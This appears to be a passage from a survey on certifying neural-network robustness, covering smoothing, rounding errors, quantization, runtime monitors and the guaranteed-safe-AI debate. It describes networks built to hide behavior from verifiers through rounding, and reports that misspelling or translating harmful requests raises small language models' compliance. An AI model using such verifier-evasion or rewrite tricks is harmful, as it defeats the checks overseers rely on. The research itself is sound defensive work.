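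Blur, shifts in position, brightness and contrast keep this property when applied together, so one vote can certify all four. For two changes of sizes a and b whose strengths simply add, with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the condition has the form

√((a/σ₁)² + (b/σ₂)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With p_A = 0.9, either change alone can reach 1.28 times its noise level, but if both grow together, each can reach only 0.91 times. The certified region is an ellipse, so to certify a full rectangle of strengths, a tester has to check that the rectangle's corners lie inside the ellipse.

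Rotation needs an extra step because turning an image by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it once by 30°, as the software interpolates between pixels each time. Li and colleagues therefore choose many angles within the range and certify each rotated image against pixel noise. They then prove that an image rotated by any angle in between differs from one of these images by less than its certified radius. The guarantee therefore covers the whole range, and they extend it to rotation combined with brightness changes and added pixel noise.

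The next table gives accuracy in percent on 500 ImageNet images. The attacks search for harmful strengths within the stated limits. An ordinary model correctly classifies 74.4% of the unmodified images.

| Changes and limits | Ordinary model under attack | Smoothed model under attack | Smoothed model, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 18.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 0.0 | 68.4 | 61.4 |
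| Blur, shift up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% | 4.0 | 47.4 | 32.8 |
| Rotation ±30° | 37.0 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 21.2 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, slight pixel noise | 14.0 | 36.4 | 26.6 |

Smoothing hardly helps against rotation alone, because the smoothed model starts with much lower accuracy on unaltered images. It helps more when the attacker adds other changes, which lower the ordinary model's accuracy by 23 points and the smoothed model's by about one. For the four changes in the third row, the attacks failed on 47.4% of the images, but the certificate covers only 32.8%. Nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed on the uncertified images that withstood these attacks.

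Li and colleagues also used a 99.9% confidence level. They used 100,000 copies per image for changes such as blur, and up to 10,000 for each chosen angle of rotation. Certifying one ImageNet image took 200 to 2,000 seconds on a single graphics processor.

Some changes, such as pixelation and zoom blur, have no convenient formula for combining two of them. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate such a change, and adds noise both inside that network and to the strength of the change. It certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images against pixelation and 44.6% against zoom blur. It shrinks the certified radius to allow for errors in the imitation, so the certificate depends on a correct limit for those errors. Its tests cover one kind of change at a time, except for brightness combined with contrast.

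The computation required remains the main obstacle. A typical certificate against pixel noise takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). The paper replaces most of these runs with a quick check, such as whether the model is confident enough on a single noisy copy. The threshold is set using a sample of typical inputs. On average, the check then has at most a 5% chance of approving an input whose prediction an attacker has changed.

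On ImageNet with a small radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of the images, and 56% passed the quick check. The check takes one run, though voting on the label takes another 50. Using full smoothing only on the images that failed the check raised the share that were certified or passed to 72%, at an average of 829 runs per image.

This approach takes less work because it gives up the guarantee for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the 5% limit doesn't apply separately to any class or group of inputs. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 inputs could fail every time and still account for only 1/500 of the failures allowed.

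### Changes that a person could make

Smoothing suits images, but many models work with features such as income, age or the number of posts on an account. People can change some of these and not others, and changing one often changes another. Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness verification samples the inputs that a person could actually reach and measures how often the prediction changes to a chosen outcome:

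1. List which features can change, in which direction and under what rules. An account holder can post more, for example, but can't reduce the account's age.
2. Add side effects, which can be random. Posting more may also increase the number of links on the account.
3. Put features that affect one another in the same group.
4. Within each group, draw a random change, check it against the rules, and redraw until one is allowed. Then add the side effects.
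5. Combine the groups into one input, and repeat until there are n inputs.
6. Run the model on all of them and count the share with the chosen outcome, called the *responsiveness*.

Drawing features one group at a time takes far fewer attempts than drawing them all at once. If there are five groups and a random change satisfies each group's rules one time in ten, finding a change that satisfies all the rules takes about 50 attempts on average with grouping and 100,000 without it.

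The zero-failure bound assumes independent inputs, and the tester meets this assumption by drawing them independently. By default it draws uniformly from the allowed changes, so the result describes the share of possible changes, not how often people would make them. Estimating responsiveness with an interval 10 percentage points wide takes 402 samples, and an interval 5 points wide takes 1,574. On a set of 1,000 credit applicants small enough to check exhaustively, 30 samples per person detected 88% of the predictions with responsiveness below the test's 10% threshold, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

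Cheon and colleagues trained models to predict rearrest using the records of 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. They allowed prior arrests to fall to zero and program participation to increase, but kept age and history of drug abuse fixed. Of the people a model predicted would be rearrested, 17.3% had a responsiveness below 1%. Allowing age or drug history to change increased responsiveness the most, which suggests that the model relied on those features more than on criminal history.

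A responsiveness below 1% doesn't prove that no allowed change would help. For example, if someone has 10 prior arrests, 4 felonies and 6 misdemeanors, the rules allow 351 versions of their record, and only one is completely clear. If only that version changed the prediction, responsiveness would be 0.3% and the test would classify the prediction as fixed. Running the model on the clear record would show whether it changes the prediction.

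A second study looked for a bot-detection model that bots couldn't easily evade. In the most accurate of 901 models, 60% of the "bot" predictions were vulnerable, meaning they could be changed too easily. One model passed a simplified check that ignored some of the links between features. It appeared to have no vulnerable predictions, but 57% were vulnerable. Under the full rules, 76 models passed. The best of these had 9.9% vulnerable predictions, and its AUC was only slightly lower than that of the most accurate model (0.727 versus 0.763).

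**Harmful requests.** Cheon and colleagues also tested how often small language models comply with harmful requests that have been misspelled, framed as role-play or translated. OLMo 2 7B complied with the fewest original requests (22.7%), but misspelling raised its rate by 32 percentage points and translation into French by 33. Llama 3.1 8B started at 27.7% and changed by less than 2 points under every rewrite. Checking whether compliance stayed below 40% took only 79 samples for OLMo and 159 for Llama. Each test applied only one rewrite, so the results don't cover requests that are both misspelled and translated.

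The fourth study examined a British model that predicts how long patients would survive without a liver transplant. Giving a simulated patient cancer should not increase predicted survival, but it often did. Under at least one of three sets of assumptions about side effects, the test flagged 12% of patients aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60.

Cheon and colleagues report using 30 samples per patient to test whether the prediction behaved sensibly in fewer than 1% of cases. Their formula requires 299 samples to support that claim. If all 30 samples show the wrong response, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that sensible responses make up less than 9.5% of cases.

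## What a guarantee says about the deployed model

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real-number arithmetic. A deployed network runs on a processor that rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

### Rounding and the order of operations

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but the next one after that is 2⁵³ + 2. Szász and colleagues use this to show why the order of operations matters. A processor that computes

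2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

from left to right rounds the first sum back to 2⁵³ and ends with 0. If it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets the right answer, 1.

A neuron often adds up hundreds of products, and the model's developer rarely chooses the order. The order depends on the processor and the software that selects routines for it, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains. In its documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural network routines, Nvidia doesn't promise identical results across chip designs for any routine. Processing ten inputs at once instead of one can also change the order.

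Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting range always contains the exact real-number answer. It is also certain to contain the deployed network's answer if the verifier adds in the same order as the device, but not otherwise. Suppose a neuron's output must be above 0.5. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round, so it gets a range from 1 to 1 and concludes that the requirement is met. A device that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision rounds the first sum to 2⁵³ and outputs 0. A more precise verifier wouldn't help, because it would only get closer to the exact real-number answer.

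Someone can build a network to exploit this gap. Szász and colleagues made some that were 98% accurate in one computing environment and 0.1% accurate in another. They tried ten configurations of eight verifiers, and each missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden behavior.

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened images until a verifier could barely prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. For some of these images, rounding errors in the running network led to a different answer after a small change that the proof had covered.

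In ordinary networks, the effect of rounding seems to be tiny. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates on three image classifiers that used 32-bit numbers. The search found them only for changes with a total size of about two millionths or less. At the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3, it found none for any test image. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. This reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the search now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared for changes thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers. Rounding therefore matters most when the weights come from an untrusted source or when the arithmetic is coarse.

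A statistical bound avoids this problem if the tester runs the samples on the deployed system, because the tests then include the same rounding.

### Certifying the arithmetic that runs

Murray's remedy extends the Lipschitz check described earlier, which certifies an input if its margin is larger than L × d. The new check requires

margin > L × d + r

where r limits how much rounding can reduce the margin, both at the input itself and anywhere within distance d of it. With L = 2 and d = 0.3, the old check needs a margin above 0.6. If r is 0.05, the new one needs a margin above 0.65.

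The next table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers and used the measurements to tighten r.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Handwritten characters | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Particle physics | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

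The penalty is largest for CIFAR-10, because its images have many pixel values and the certified change is small compared with their total size. Each check takes a few milliseconds. With 16-bit numbers, r is so large that the method certifies nothing. The method also doesn't yet cover special accelerator chips or routines that merge several operations into one.

Another remedy is to design the network so that it never needs to round. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a neuron's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of all the terms it adds total at most 2²⁴, then no partial sum can exceed 2²⁴. Every order of addition therefore gives the same exact answer. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks for tasks such as checking card numbers.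 Mostly using this argument, they certified 12 of them for every input in a stated domain. For the card-number network, that domain was all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. Switching to faster, less precise arithmetic, such as 16-bit, voids the certificates. The method also depends on simple weights and exact rules, which a network trained to recognize photographs doesn't have.

Whole-number arithmetic can also make a trained model reproducible. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converted a small language model to integers, and it gave bit-for-bit identical output on two different types of processor. But the conversion produced a new model, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. The two models ranked the same next token first at 509 of 512 positions, and differed at three where the top two options were nearly tied.

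An engineer can verify the integer version directly, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification remains NP-complete for networks with a fixed, limited precision. A proof about the integer version must also rule out overflow, where a result is too large for the number format. An 8-bit number with four binary digits after the point can only range from −8 to 7.9375. Moving the point to the right widens the range but increases rounding errors, a trade-off that *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes.

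In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap between the verified model and the one that runs. They define, run and verify a network within the proof assistant Lean, so that theorems can refer to the same definition that runs. *TorchLean* can model limited-precision arithmetic as well as exact numbers, but code on a graphics processor still runs outside Lean.

Rounding can change whether an input counts as a counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues, the organizers of the 2026 verification competition, reran each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it kept its points, but the organizers didn't use that counterexample to penalize another tool's proof. The fixed environment makes these decisions repeatable, but a different environment could still give a different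 result in borderline cases.

### What the specification leaves out

Even a proof that accounts for all rounding covers only what the specification includes. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' networks calculates income tax from a person's income and filing status, and its certificate guarantees an error of at most $1.90 under the 2024 rate schedule. The network has no input for tax credits, so it can overstate a family's tax by thousands of dollars without violating the certificate.

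A specification may also exclude combinations of inputs that are each valid alone. Another network in the same collection detects whether a chess position is check. Its certificate covers only positions with at most one piece on each square, exactly one white king and no kings on neighboring squares. If image-recognition software reads a photograph of the board and reports both a knight and a bishop on one square, the network may detect a check that doesn't exist.

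A proof compares the network with a reference, which can itself be wrong. The language model wrote one constant in the day-of-week network as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by a day. Comparing the network with a correct calendar revealed the mistake. If the reference calendar had contained the same mistake, the proof would have certified every wrong answer.

The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule that only checks authenticity would miss the problem.

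A proof about one program doesn't cover the programs it interacts with. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a program proven never to run two motors in opposite directions. The program might still send a series of harmless-looking requests to a remote database server and trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

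### When the model or its inputs change

A proof about one photograph stays true as long as the model's weights and arithmetic stay the same. But new photographs arrive without a proof, and the share that a verifier can certify may fall as conditions change. A statistical bound can itself become wrong when conditions change. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without human intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The zero-failure formula gives a weaker bound, about three per million miles at 95% confidence.) Neither figure is reliable if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

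Updating a model's weights voids a proof about it, even if its ordinary test results don't get worse. In the toy model with a score of 1.5 − a − b, the lowest score is 0.1 when the strengths a and b are each at most 0.7. Suppose an update lowers the starting score to 1.35. The model still passes every single-change test, even at full strength, but it fails with a score of −0.05 when both strengths are 0.7.

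The safest response is to verify the new model from scratch. Calculating how much the two versions can differ, which is called differential verification, may take less computation. If the update lowers the toy model's score by at most 0.05 anywhere in the region, and the old minimum was 0.1, the new minimum is at least 0.05. Murray notes that existing methods of this kind assume exact arithmetic for both versions, so they don't solve the rounding problem.

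Developers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) report that the resulting errors in image classifiers are rare and hard to predict, but can be serious. Errors are most likely on inputs where the model's top two answers have nearly equal scores.

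According to Karim, if quantization changes each option's score by at most ε, the model's answer stays the same whenever the top option led by more than 2ε. In the language model test, the largest error observed on 512 tokens was 0.21, so a lead of more than 0.42 would have been safe. Another text could produce a larger error, so an engineer would need a proven limit on ε to guarantee that the answer stays the same.

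Kushner and colleagues warn that radiation or a deliberate attack can also flip stored bits in a deployed device, which alters the model without any visible sign. They propose storing three copies of the most significant bits.

**Inputs outside the envelope.** A network usually gives an answer even when an input is outside the range its certificate covers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list what their networks do in such cases, along with a cheap check for each:

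| Network | Certified for | Result outside that range | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | real dates from 1600 to 2399 | some weekday | validate the date |
| Income tax | incomes up to $2 million | growing error | flag higher incomes |
| Sudoku | completely filled grids | "invalid" for unfinished grids | count the filled cells |
| Shortest path | distances up to 4,096 | 4,096 | flag an output of 4,096 |

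If every step of a path has length 5, the shortest-path network is correct for 819 steps, a distance of 4,095. At 820 steps the distance is 4,100, but the network outputs 4,096. A user who didn't know about the limit would have no reason to doubt the answer.

### What monitors can restore

The checks in the table work because dates and incomes have exact meanings. It is much harder to decide whether a photograph contains more fog than the certificate allows. A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a system during use and can stop it, would have to estimate the fog from the photograph, and its estimate could be wrong.

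A monitor also has to check combinations. The toy model with a score of 1.5 − a − b is safe whenever a + b is below 1.5. A monitor that limits each strength separately to 1 lets through a = b = 1, where the model fails. A limit of 0.7 on each is safe, but it rejects a = 1 with b = 0.2, which is also safe. Only a monitor that adds the two strengths can allow all the safe cases and reject the others. For a real model, somebody first has to find out which combinations are safe.

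A monitor's guarantee depends on accurate measurements. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that run on robots, makes this point about control barrier functions, rules that keep a machine out of dangerous states. Suppose a robot must stay at least one meter from people, and a monitor stops it when the measured distance falls below 1.2 meters. If the sensor overestimates distances by 0.3 meters, the robot can come within 0.9 meters of someone before the monitor reacts. The survey also warns that changed conditions can weaken the monitor as well as the model. For example, heavy rain might affect a sensor that both rely on.

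Murray's check is fast enough to run on each input as it arrives, so a system could refer uncertified inputs to a person. Small changes to those inputs might alter the answer. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the check only establishes that nearby inputs get the same answer. A fall in the share of certified inputs would give an early warning that conditions had changed, and an engineer could then run new tests.

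### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of highly capable AI systems should have to provide numerical safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They doubt that testing alone can produce these guarantees. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

The proposal called *guaranteed safe AI* has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification within the world model. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the danger when it is uncertain. The guarantee can therefore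 be only as good as the world model.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain internal bugs wouldn't make the program fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

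Many dangers are also far harder to model than a landing. For example, some people hope to prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading 2022 simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and estimates that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

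A customer also has to know that a proof describes the product they are using. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which model is answering. Karim's integer method could help, because anyone with the weights could repeat the calculation and compare the results bit for bit, but Karim leaves a full guarantee against a dishonest server to future work.

One commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson argues against a stronger claim than the proposals make. The proposals include narrower goals, such as a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This seems much more achievable, because software can compare a requested DNA sequence with a list without simulating a human body. But such a proof would cover only the pathogens on the list.

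Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe systems, also replied to Dickson. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could submit a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design. He said his aim was to protect infrastructure, including the hardware AI runs on, from attack. Another commenter thought this would usefully supplement other safety work but solve only part of the problem, because a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

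Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Murray developed the proofs for the rounding method with Claude Code and ChatGPT, checked them with the proof assistant Rocq, and then reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements. This supports Omohundro's expectation that AI would soon make verification practical for more systems. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help enough with world models and specifications. Murray's review concentrated on that part of the work, checking whether the formal statements matched their intended meaning.

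Recent research agendas mostly support the narrower goals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems and that access controls limit what it can read or change, while accepting that verification can't remove every risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area and notes that a guarantee can cover just some parts of a system. The talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further, proposing to ban artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) unless it comes with numerical safety bounds.

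### What regulators and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. The Act doesn't require a proof. The article sets no numerical failure rate and doesn't list combinations to test, so a developer has to choose the rate and the combinations and justify them.

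The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and to carry out a new conformity assessment if a system is substantially modified. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

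The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to select and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. It does not set a pass mark, so the user still has to decide which inputs the proof should cover and how large a change the network must withstand.

In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on applying formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They examined properties such as stability (small changes in the sensor readings shouldn't greatly alter the estimate) and monotonicity (signs of greater wear shouldn't increase it). Engineers can state both as formulas because the inputs are measurements with known physical meanings. EASA and Collins treated proofs of these properties as one part of the evidence for approval, alongside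 evidence about training data, testing and the rest of the aircraft system.
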